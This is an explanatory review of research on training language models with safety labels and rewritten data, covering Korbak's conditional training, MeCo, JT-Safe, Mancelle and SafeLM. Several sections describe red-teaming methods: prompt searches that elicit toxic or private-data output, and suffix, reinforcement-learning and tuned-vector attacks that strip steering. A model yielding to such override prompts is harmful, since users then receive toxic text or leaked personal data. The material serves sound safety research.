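Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short passages without a prompt and averaged their scores. On toxicity, the ordinary model scored 0.0141 and the conditional model 0.0011, a reduction by a factor of about 13. A low average could still include a few very toxic passages, so they also estimated the worst score expected in 25 samples, which fell by up to a factor of ten. Scores under conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended.

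Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing undesirable text, and it beat conditional training on PEP8. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity well but helped only slightly with personal data and code style. Both weighted regressions improved little on ordinary training, as expected given their mild weights.

In a harder test than generating passages without a prompt, the researchers used InstructGPT to search for prompts that would make each model produce text with bad scores. They started with a pool of human-written prompts and averaged the scores of many completions of each. They then drew four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high (bad) scores, and had InstructGPT write 20 more using the four as examples. After ten rounds, the conditional model's average score across the pool was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal data. According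 to the blog post, it was also much lower than the ordinary model's score after only one round.

Conditional training made bad completions rarer on average, but a prompt with a strong enough pattern could override the "good" label. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the ordinary model produced completions with an average score of 0.96, against 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal data, the ordinary model scored 0.036 and the conditional model 0.058. The conditional model's worst prompt there was a list of e-mail addresses, which the model presumably continued despite the label. On PEP8, the worst prompts scored 0.41 and 0.71 respectively, but those scores included the prompt itself, which was already badly formatted. Scores for every objective rose through all ten rounds of the search, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts.

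The model from unlikelihood training resisted this search best on toxicity, and its worst prompt scored 0.008. It also had very low accuracy on a word-prediction test, so its low toxicity may partly reflect damage to its ability to write at all.

### Divergence from GPT-3

Their main measure of general capability was how far a model's predictions were from those of the much larger GPT-3. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions. Korbak and colleagues estimated it from $N=4096$ passages $x_k$ that GPT-3 had written:

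$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[\log p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_k)-\log p(x_k)\bigr]$$

A low value means the small model assigns GPT-3's writing about the same probability as GPT-3 does. For Python, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model for code. They used the same passages for every model, so the first term is constant and only the second affects the ranking. Comparing two models by this measure therefore amounts to comparing their ordinary next-token loss on text by GPT-3.

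Measuring divergence from GPT-3 favours ordinary training, as the researchers acknowledge, because GPT-3 was trained the same way and also writes some toxic text. Suppose 1% of GPT-3's passages are toxic, and a safer model gives each of those a hundredth of the probability that GPT-3 does. This adds $0.01\times\ln 100\approx 0.05$ to the divergence, even though the model has lost no useful ability. The effect may be small in practice, since the researchers got very similar results when they used an InstructGPT model as the reference.

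By this measure, conditional training gave the best trade-off. On toxicity, it had the lowest divergence and the lowest toxicity of the five alternatives. On personal data and PEP8, no alternative beat it on both divergence and the goal itself. Filtering had the largest divergence on those two goals. That fits the usual worry about training only on safe data, since GPT-3's writing contains many names. The filtered model was also trained on fewer distinct documents, each repeated several times.

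Control tokens themselves may account for some of the remaining gap between conditional and ordinary training. A model trained on text with a label before nearly every sentence assigns a high probability to a label at the start of each new sentence. GPT-3's passages have no labels, so the researchers put a "good" label at the front of each one, but for ordinary text they added none between sentences. In an appendix that Korbak repeats in his thesis, they conjecture that text without these labels is unfamiliar enough to the model to raise the divergence. To counter this, they left the label off a random 1% of training sentences. The divergence fell slightly, with a negligible effect on undesirable output. This supports the conjecture but doesn't show how much of the gap the labels caused.

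### Language benchmarks and code

Benchmarks test capability more directly. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when doing so requires following the whole passage. The conditional models scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones in both the toxicity and personal data runs. Most of the other methods lost accuracy, especially in the toxicity runs.

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on eight tasks, which tests what its internal representations contain rather than what it tends to write. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation over three fine-tuning runs.

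| Objective | Toxicity runs | Personal-data runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 72.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conditional | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.9 |
| Filtering | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.6 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.6 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 ± 0.8 | 72.7 ± 0.4 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 ± 1.6 | 70.1 ± 2.3 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4 after the same kind of fine-tuning, so pretraining added 18.7 points. Compared with ordinary pretraining, conditional training lowered the score by 0.7 points in the toxicity runs and raised it by 0.4 in the others, both within the noise. Some individual tasks show a clearer loss. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the conditional model for toxicity scored 76.2 and the ordinary one 77.9, with standard deviations below 0.3. But those deviations come from repeating only the fine-tuning, and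 a new pretraining seed could plausibly change the score by as much as the gap between the two models.

Filtering lowered the GLUE score by only about one point, which is surprising because the filtered model diverged widely from GPT-3 on personal data. A model can evidently imitate GPT-3 badly and still learn nearly everything it needs for GLUE.

The weighted regressions probably collapsed in the toxicity runs because they made too few parameter updates, not because of the reward. Both used batches sixteen times as large as the ordinary run's on the same number of tokens, so they made a sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-data runs, where all the batches were the same size, advantage-weighted regression scored 72.7. The reward weights also differed between the two sets of runs, so this comparison doesn't prove that batch size was the cause, but the 58.2 in the toxicity runs is poor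 evidence that weighting text by reward destroys capability.

Conditional training lost its lead on code. HumanEval gives a model descriptions of small programs and runs the model's attempts against test cases. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 10 attempts, or one of 100, passed. Ordinary training did better than every alternative, except that filtering matched it with 100 attempts. Both weighted regressions matched or beat conditional training. Filtering had the largest divergence from Codex but the best HumanEval result of the five alternatives, so which method did the most harm depends on the measure of capability used.

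The HumanEval setup may have put the conditional model at a disadvantage. In training, nearly every line of code had a label before it. When measuring style, the researchers let the model write a "good" label before each new line and removed the labels afterwards. For HumanEval, they gave one label at the start and blocked all others, so the model had to write whole programs in a format it had seen in about 1% of its training lines. Allowing labels on every line would be an easy way to find out how much of the drop in score is due to this restriction. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, and a model this small probably solves few of them, so a visible gap could reflect a difference of only a few programs.

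Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied, and filtering did so to a lesser degree. The researchers measured variety over 2,048 samples per model as the entropy of single tokens, which is high when a model uses many different words about equally often. The unlikelihood and weighted models kept their variety but repeated themselves slightly more within a passage. None of these effects was large. Some drop in variety is also desirable, because a model that has stopped writing insults or strangers' names uses a smaller vocabulary.

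### Feedback throughout or only at the end

All these results compare safety pretraining with no safety training. To compare it with safety training that starts later, the researchers took ordinary models 50% and 90% of the way through pretraining and continued training them with each of the five feedback objectives. They retuned the learning rate and batch size for each. Every run used the same text in the same order.

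Conditional training from the start ended at 0.0013 items of personal data per character, or about one item in 770 characters. Feedback in the last half of training gave 0.0018, and feedback in the last tenth gave 0.0023. The paper describes the 0.0023 result as fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", which must be a misprint because the whole training set is 3.3 billion tokens. Korbak's thesis repeats it, but the blog post and the paper's own captions give about 330 million, which is a tenth of the training set. The paper also says that training with feedback from the start was "two to three times more effective" than adding it in the last tenth, but 0.0023 is only 1.8 times 0.0013.

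The gap was also clear for toxicity. Models given feedback early held up better against searches for prompts that elicit bad output. On personal data, the conditional model scored as badly after ten rounds of searching as a late-trained model did after one.

The researchers suggest in the post that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, which they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis. They admit that there is little evidence for it. Studies have found that language models retain their training data while learning new tasks, and that larger models retain more of it, but nothing in the new training pushed those models to forget.

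At least part of the gap has simpler explanations. A model with labels throughout saw ten times as much labelled text as one with labels only in the last tenth, so the amount of feedback varied along with its timing. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the amount matters. But more may not always be necessary, since Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text. The late-trained models also had to learn two new tokens, which made both behaviour and capability worse for about the first 100 million tokens of late training, nearly a third of the shorter run.

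The late-trained models were also fine-tuned on a tenth of the pretraining budget, which is generous by the paper's own account. The earlier fine-tuning projects it cites used between 0.1% and 1.6%. At those shares the gap might well be wider, unless the fine-tuning method made much better use of each token.

Reinforcement learning may be such a method. The researchers tried it with a penalty for drifting from the original model, but left it out of the comparison because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The post gives another reason, that supervised fine-tuning allowed a more like-for-like comparison. Either way, the experiment does not compare safety pretraining with a modern post-training pipeline. None of the models learned to follow instructions or refuse requests, and low toxicity in unprompted text is weak evidence of whether an assistant would help with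 a harmful task. The researchers expected pretraining with feedback to need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, and proposed it mainly as a way to reduce how much RLHF a model needs afterwards, but they did not test whether it does.

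## Labels in larger models: toxicity, source, context and learned features

Labelling sentences as good or bad slightly reduced a 124-million-parameter model's performance on language benchmarks, and reduced it somewhat more on code. Later teams have labelled the pretraining text of much larger models, using toxicity instructions, web addresses, publication details and hundreds of learned features. Where they compared the result with a closely matched model, average capability was usually within about a point of that model's. The main exception is that a model that depends on its labels can do much worse without them. The controlled comparisons measured toxicity, steering or knowledge, but not how often a model complies with harmful requests.

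### What a label adds to prediction

Pretraining text comes from many sources, and an ordinary model has to work out from the preceding words which kind of text it is continuing. If $f$ is the kind of text, $x_t$ the next token and $x_{<t}$ everything before it, the model's prediction is a mixture:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_f p(f\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},f)$$

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, apply this formula to a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose that in a passage about a politician, the next word is an insult with probability 0.0001 on Wikipedia and 0.02 on Reddit, and that the passage so far is 90% likely to come from Wikipedia. The insult then has a probability of

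$$0.9\times 0.0001+0.1\times 0.02\approx 0.0021$$

and about 96% of that comes from the one-in-ten chance that the page is from Reddit. Now someone adds two chatty sentences to the prompt, each five times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds shift from 9 to 1 for Wikipedia to 25 to 9 for Reddit, and the insult's probability rises to about 0.015, seven times what it was. A label that says "Wikipedia" replaces the first factor with certainty. The probability is then 0.0001, with or without the chatty sentences.

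That last step assumes that the chatty sentences change only the guess about the source, but the preceding text also appears in the second factor, $p(x_t\mid x_{<t},f)$, so a prompt can still affect the next token even when the label is fixed. For example, a Wikipedia article that has quoted three insults may well quote a fourth. This is probably why a list of e-mail addresses could override the "good" label in the 124-million-parameter model.

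The formula also suggests how labels could reduce capability. Ordinary training requires a model to estimate both factors. A model that always receives the label during training never has to estimate $p(f\mid x_{<t})$, so it may estimate it poorly when the label is missing.

### Toxicity labels at 1.3 billion parameters

In 2023 Google added control tokens for toxicity to a small fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text, and claimed that the tokens gave control over toxicity without affecting other capabilities. Testing this claim requires a second model that differs only in the labels. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA made that comparison in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), using smaller models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 190 billion and 300 billion tokens.

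They scored text in chunks of 2,000 tokens with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Their better method added an ordinary sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before chunks that scored below 0.1, and a corresponding sentence marking the text as toxic before those that scored 0.5 or more. Chunks in between got no label, and neither did a random tenth of the rest, so about 65% of the corpus was unlabeled. For comparison, they also trained a model on a filtered corpus, in which other text replaced the 4% of chunks that scored 0.5 or more.

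Each model wrote 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts, and the researchers counted how often at least one was toxic. With the non-toxic sentence in front of the prompt, this happened 61% less often than with the ordinary model, compared with a 17% reduction from filtering. The sentence accounted for about 54 percentage points of the 61% reduction, leaving about 7% without it, less than filtering achieved. As in the study by Korbak and colleagues, the same classifier supplied both the labels and the final scores.

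Without the sentence, the labelled models scored about the same as the ordinary ones on average across five benchmarks, including LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA. They were also 1.3% better at recognising offensive text, a skill that filtering might damage. Prabhumoye and colleagues got similar results in all four pairings of model size and data, which is decent evidence against a large loss of capability at this scale. Leaving most of the corpus unlabelled probably helped preserve capability.

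### Web addresses as labels

A label can make a model safer even if it isn't about safety. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues at Princeton put each document's web domain in front of it, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covered only the document, so the model did not learn to predict domains. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training. They call the method MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown.

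In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used MeCo to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. The model averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so they say MeCo needs 33% less data.

The 33% figure is less certain than it looks. Training the ordinary model on 50% more data raised its average score by only one point, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated data saving. If MeCo's true gain were half a point, the saving would be nearer 20%. More than half of the total gain came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where the score rose by 5.2 points. Across the other nine, the average gain was about 0.5 points, and scores fell on three of them, by up to 1.6 points. Each result also comes from a single training run.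 However, MeCo scored higher than ordinary training at all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three different corpora. A small gain is therefore plausible, and a large loss is very unlikely.

The final phase is essential. The researchers also trained a model with addresses on every document to the end and tested it without them:

| Training text | ARC Challenge | Ten-task average |
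|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 42.7 | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90% of documents | 43.1 | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90% of training, then none (MeCo) | 44.1 | 56.7 |

On ARC Challenge, the model trained with addresses throughout lost nearly four-fifths of its margin over chance. This fits the mixture formula, because without an address the model has to identify the kind of text for itself, which it never had to do in training. The format is also new to it, since every document it had seen began with an address. Whichever caused the loss, leaving addresses off a tenth of the training text was enough to repair it. Korbak and colleagues left the label off only 1% of sentences, which may have been too few to have the same effect.

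Addresses still worked as labels after the final phase. When the researchers prompted the model with only en.wikipedia.org, its average toxicity was several times lower than that of an ordinary model prompted without an address. They used the same classifier and number of samples as Korbak and colleagues. The Wikipedia address also made the ordinary model less toxic, though by a smaller amount. That model had learned some of the association between addresses and text because its training text already contained enough web addresses.

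The address also affected accuracy. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A label can bring out knowledge that the model already has. But this kind of control offers little protection against a hostile user, because anyone who can write the prompt can include a bad address. The researchers did not test how the labels interact with post-training, which would change how much an address affects the model.

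Hashed addresses, with each domain replaced by a fixed random string, helped just as much, and the ten-task average was still 56.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels speed up learning by indicating which documents belong together, whatever the labels mean. When the label was only the ending of the address, such as "org", the average was 56.2. A safety label with two values sorts documents even more coarsely, so it probably won't speed up learning much.

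### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden drawback of labels, using artificial text whose true categories they knew. They generated strings of symbols with a context-free grammar, which starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with two or three others according to fixed rules. Their grammar had five levels, and they picked one of two rule sets at each level, which gave $2^5=32$ hidden kinds of string. The labels named the rule sets for none, one, three or all five of the levels. Half of the training strings had these labels, and the rest had only blank placeholders.

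After training, the researchers gave each model the start of a string without labels and checked whether it completed the string grammatically. The table gives the percentage of correct completions.

| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
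| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Given five-token prompts, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely, but with 25 tokens they matched or slightly beat the model trained without labels. To see why, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the hidden rule sets from each network's internal activity. After a five-token prompt, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but by 50 or 100 tokens the gap to the unlabelled model had mostly closed. The labels had evidently made the models worse at estimating $p(f\mid x_{<t})$ from little evidence, even though half of the training strings had no labels.

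A developer who monitored only average next-token loss would have missed this problem, because the loss on text without labels was about the same for every model. This is probably because only the first few tokens of a long string are hard to identify as one kind of text or another.

Real language is much less tidy than these strings, and a short English question reveals a good deal about what kind of text it is. The experiment also had no final phase without labels, which might have restored the missing skill. Still, it leads to the testable prediction that labels should help real models more when the prompt is long.

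### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested that prediction on web text. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with labels on a random 90% of documents. They used three kinds of label: the full web address, a quality score from 0 to 5 for how educational the page is, and the page's topic and format (576 combinations). They then tested the models without labels, using either no worked examples or five, and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks.

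| Label in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address, then none (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only addresses helped, and only with the longer prompts, as expected from the grammar experiment. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the ordinary one trained on 100 billion. But MeCo itself brought no gain. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in the corpus, the model and how the benchmarks were run could explain the failed replication. A one-point gain may also be too small to reproduce reliably from single runs.

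The quality score is the closest of these labels to a safety score, since a classifier assigns it and it ranks text from bad to good. It also produced the clearest sign of reduced capability. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with quality scores was about 4 points below the ordinary one in both tests, which is more than a change of random seed usually causes. Putting the top quality score in front of the questions raised its accuracy with five examples from 41.0% to 44.3%, close to the ordinary model's 45.1%. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from leaving out the label rather than from a lack of knowledge.

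*Beyond URLs* (2025) extends the comparison and finds that placing fine-grained quality scores or topic labels before the text also lets a model reach the 100-billion-token result with 60 billion tokens. The earlier scores may therefore have done worse because they were too coarse, not because of what they measured. Combining a web address with a fine-grained quality score did not help further.

Labels that don't speed up training can still steer a model. Fan and colleagues strengthened the effect of a label by comparing the model's raw scores for the next token with and without it. If $z$ is the score without the label and $z_c$ the score with it, they used

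$$z+\gamma\,(z_c-z)$$

so that $\gamma=1$ is ordinary use of the label and larger values exaggerate its effect. They settled on 1.5 after trying several values. Topic labels worked well here and have the advantage that people can read them. The method roughly doubles the computation for each token, because the model has to run twice, and it distorts the model's probabilities, which would harm calibration.

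### World context at 35 billion parameters

China Mobile has used labelled pretraining text in a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters. *JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) calls these labels "world context". They include a text's date, place, author, subject, emotional tone and intended age group, as well as the standing of the site or journal that published it. A safety model also checks each document, and the result becomes part of the context. The context is meant to help the model treat a claim on a government website as different evidence from the same claim on a personal blog.

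Pretraining began with 4.5 trillion tokens of general text. A second stage of 1.5 trillion tokens added the context, and a short stage on long documents followed. The table compares models trained with and without the context, both as base models and after post-training. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. Forbidden and StrongReject measure refusal of harmful requests, and XSTest also tests for over-refusal.

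| Benchmark | Base, no context | Base, context | Post-trained, no context | Post-trained, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.4 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.1 | 49.8 | 60.1 | 65.1 |
| GPQA | 37.4 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 | 35.6 | 51.8 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| Forbidden | 82.7 | 87.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| StrongReject | 84.3 | 84.2 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| XSTest | 84.2 | 86.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |

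Among the base models, those trained with context scored about 4 points higher on Forbidden and the same on StrongReject. Scores on both tests were high for models without post-training, which usually continue a harmful request instead of refusing it, so the judges may have counted some useless answers as safe. Most general scores rose, but MMLU-Pro fell by 4.3 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that drop because the test is large.

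Post-training accounts for most of the final safety. It raised the Forbidden score of the model pretrained without context from 82.7% to 99.1%, and the model pretrained with context ended only 0.3 points higher. The difference was larger on StrongReject, where the model without context failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests and the model with context about 4%.

These differences are hard to attribute to the context. The second stage also contained more code, mathematics and science, which could easily explain a 16-point gain in mathematics. Post-training differed too, because only the model with context was rewarded for answers that the system could trace to reliable training documents. The 17-point gap on GPQA after post-training could have come from either change.

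In a cleaner test, Feng and colleagues replaced the second-stage text that carried context with text that did not, and kept the rest of that stage's data fixed. The model trained with context did better on average over eight general benchmarks, with the clearest gains on MMLU and ARC Challenge. They also report a lower training loss, but this is weak evidence because any useful label makes the next token easier to predict while the label is there. In the grammar experiment, that advantage disappeared as soon as the labels were removed.

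The successor, *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), adds notes on how a text's argument is organised and what a reader should learn from it. As with MeCo, the context comes before the document and doesn't count towards the loss. The model, again with 35 billion parameters, refused 99.8% of StrongReject's requests, compared with 90.6% for Qwen3-32B and 99.0% for the newer Qwen3.5-35B. On many of the other safety tests, every model scored above 97%, so those results do little to distinguish them.

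These comparisons can't isolate the effect of context, because the other developers used different data, architectures and post-training. The comparison of general capability also gives 65.3% as the best HellaSwag result for a model of this size, although GPT-3 had already scored 78.1% in Ouyang and colleagues' tests. A reference score that low suggests an unfavourable test format, so the new model's 22-point lead means little. The new model also trailed by 25 points on SEAL and 21 on GAIA, two tests of work as an agent, which doesn't fit the claim that safety didn't reduce general capability.

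Feng and colleagues also ran experiments that varied only the context. In continued pretraining, the context improved scores on MMLU and two Chinese knowledge tests throughout the run. In fine-tuning, it raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 81.5% to 86.5%, and scores on two Chinese exam benchmarks by less than half a point, but it lowered Qwen3-235B's scores on both exam benchmarks. These tests of knowledge and truthfulness support the view that context doesn't reduce capability, but they don't measure whether it makes a model refuse more harmful requests.

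Here too, the model often failed to use its contextual knowledge when a user's request was short. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned it with a system prompt (text that a developer places before every conversation) asking for careful and safe answers. In effect, the developer supplies the label that the user's request lacks.

### Learned features in a separate channel

All the labels described so far go into the same input as the text, so a user can imitate or contradict them. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle, a model with a second input reserved for labels. They also wanted far more labels than a developer could choose by hand, because adding one later would require pretraining again.

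The researchers took the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another model's internal activity using a few active features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. The autoencoder had 65,536 features and described one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The researchers discarded unclear features with help from a language model, then merged the rest into groups of similar meaning. The larger Mancelle model, with about 3 billion parameters, uses 844 of these groups as labels.

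Training works as follows:

1. The researchers divide each document into segments of about 256 tokens and run each segment through Gemma and the autoencoder separately.
2. A label counts as active if any feature in its group is active anywhere in the segment. The model receives a selection of active labels ("this is present") and inactive ones ("this is absent").
3. An encoder, which is a separate stack of layers, processes these labels. The part of the network that writes text can read the encoder's output, but nothing flows back, so no text in the prompt can change it.
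4. The model learns to predict the next token from the text and the labels together. The researchers also splice together pieces of text, so that earlier text is a poorer guide to what follows and the labels matter more.
5. An additional output learns to predict which labels will be active in the next segment.

The fifth step handles missing labels. Mancelle explicitly estimates $p(f\mid x_{<t})$ and feeds its predictions back in as labels when nobody supplies any. A user steers the model by blending these predictions with labels for the desired concept, which the system can derive from examples or a one-sentence description.

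The tests covered 100 concepts, and a language model judged whether each reply contained the requested concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The most relevant comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. The researchers fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt. Before any attack, this version of Pythia steered more strongly than Mancelle.

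Three kinds of attack were then used to try to remove the concept from the reply. In one, a language model proposed up to eight suffixes for the prompt. In another, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning wrote the suffixes. The third and strongest added four input vectors that were tuned directly against the model and need not correspond to any words. The table gives either the share of the concept score that remained or the number of concepts removed.

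| Steering method | Proposed suffixes | Trained attacker | Tuned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels from examples | 92% kept | 2 of 37 removed | 81–91% kept |
| Mancelle, labels from a description | 88% kept | 1 of 33 removed | 81–92% kept |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on instructions | 85% kept | 21 of 47 removed | 33–42% kept |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on lists of labels | 73% kept | 11 of 33 removed | 33–42% kept |

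Fine-tuning did nearly as well as the separate channel against the weakest attack, but clearly worse against the stronger ones. Qwen2.5-3B, a much more capable model steered only by its prompt, kept just 26% under the weakest attack. In a smaller experiment, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept after the attacks, while an ordinary model with matching size, data and training scored at most 0.83. This makes it more likely that the design is responsible.

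The protection covers only attacks made through the prompt. When the attackers could also tune vectors that feed into 14 of the model's internal layers, they removed most of the steering. Castillo and colleagues add that a prompt might manipulate the labels the model predicts for itself, though they expect such an attack to require access to the model's internals. The concepts in these tests were not harmful requests, so we don't yet know whether a "refuse this" label would resist attacks equally well.

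Mancelle scored slightly lower than Pythia on most tests of general capability. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, against 38.6% for Pythia, and 55.0% on the easy set of ARC, against 59.6%. On the ARC Challenge set, Mancelle led by a point. These scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test had 500 questions and that each difference has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. On HumanEval, Mancelle solved 23 problems and Pythia 25. Pythia also had a higher average over a wider set of tasks, 0.338 against 0.317, so a small loss in general capability is likely.

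Castillo and colleagues blame repeated data for the loss. Mancelle was trained on 54 billion tokens repeated almost ten times, while Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens of a different corpus. Their explanation is reasonable, but the splicing could also have done harm by making the training text less coherent, and a comparison with Pythia can't separate the two effects.

The researchers repeated text to save computation. Labelling the 54 billion tokens took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining. A developer with a fixed budget would then have to use a smaller model or less training. Web addresses avoid this extra computation because most web corpora already include them.

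## SafeLM: harmful pages rewritten, refused, explained and tagged

A label alone leaves harmful text in the corpus unchanged. Maini and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined labels with three kinds of new text: harmful pages rewritten with context, dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and moral lessons. They trained SafeLM, a family of 1.7-billion-parameter models, on about 600 billion tokens. After benign fine-tuning, the safest model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the raw text. About half of that safety advantage comes from a special way of generating answers. They also claim that general capability did not suffer, and their benchmark scores mostly support this for the new text, but their April 2025 table omits the safest model.

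The raw corpus was already fairly clean. Most of its web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for educational value, and the rest was mathematics, programming questions and synthetic educational text. The comparison is therefore with a corpus that was cleaner than average and had less harmful text to remove.

### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, score a sample of web pages for harm. Each page receives the score of its most harmful part, and that score determines how the page is handled.

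| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for everyone, including young children | Kept as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, passing references to alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal acts | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |
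| 5 | Threats, instructions for illegal acts, published private data | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |

The scale is strict. A page that briefly mentions a weapon scores 3, so a good deal of ordinary history and news must get that score. "Safe-only" training in this study uses only pages that score 0, so it excludes far more than a typical toxicity filter would.

Scoring a whole corpus with GPT-4o-mini would be expensive, so the researchers used two cheaper scorers. One was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model given the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was a text classifier with 137 million parameters, which they trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. They kept the higher of the two scores for each page. On a held-out sample, this combination caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, compared with 89% for Qwen alone, 77% for the small classifier alone and 10% for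 Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

Taking the higher score also produces more false alarms, which the researchers accepted to catch more harmful text. Among the models they tried and rejected, Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about motorized sunglasses a score of 4 because of "potential radiation exposure", and a small version of Qwen gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. About a quarter of the pages that deserved a 3 or more still got a lower score from the combined scorer. Many of those pages probably scored at least 1, so they would still have been rewritten.

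### Rewriting the milder pages

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages with scores of 1 to 3, each time in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends. Its instructions were to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. The researchers released the rewritten pages, about 100 billion tokens, as SafeWeb.

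The researchers needed several attempts to get the model to keep the facts. Their first prompt asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, and the output left out important parts of the original. They got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud and telling the model not to drop any ideas.

Even so, the published example loses information. The original page about the lynching postcard gives the place (Duluth, Minnesota), the year (1920) and the number of victims, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The printed part of the rewrite, a conversation between a parent and a child, contains none of this. It adds that people were hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't say. A model trained only on the printed part would learn less about the lynching than one trained on the original page, though the rest of the conversation may include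 some of the missing facts.

The published prompts all specify text for middle-school pupils. If all of SafeWeb was used in training, about a sixth of the training text was written for children of around twelve. Because this text is clear and explicit, it could plausibly help a small model with simple reasoning but give it less practice with dense factual prose.

### Refusals and moral lessons from the worst pages

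For pages with a score of 4 or 5, a language model wrote dialogues instead of rewrites. In each dialogue, a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines. One of the researchers' examples of a text that scores 4 argues for overthrowing the government because its members are corrupt. In a dialogue based on a page like this, the user might ask for a leaflet calling for an armed uprising. The assistant would refuse without insulting the user, explain the danger, and perhaps offer to help with a letter to an elected representative. The researchers replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that a model trained on the dialogues would not connect refusing with only one format. They call the collection RefuseWeb.

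Llama 3.1 8B then turned these dialogues into articles in the style of an educational website. The article in this example might explain lawful ways to oppose corruption. It would present the principle behind the refusal without mentioning the user or the request. Because the article is based on the dialogue, not the original page, it can't recover facts the dialogue left out. The pipeline mostly replaces the content of the worst pages with lessons about conduct.

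### A tag in the middle of harmful text

SafeLM uses a control token, or tag, to mark text as potentially unsafe. Maini and colleagues insert it at random positions in segments that their scorers rate as unsafe. The number of tags equals 5% of the segment's length, so a 20-token sentence would get one tag on average. Safe text never contains a tag. Because the tags go into the raw harmful text, the tagged model is apparently also trained on harmful pages in their original form, unlike the models whose training data includes only the rewritten versions of those pages.

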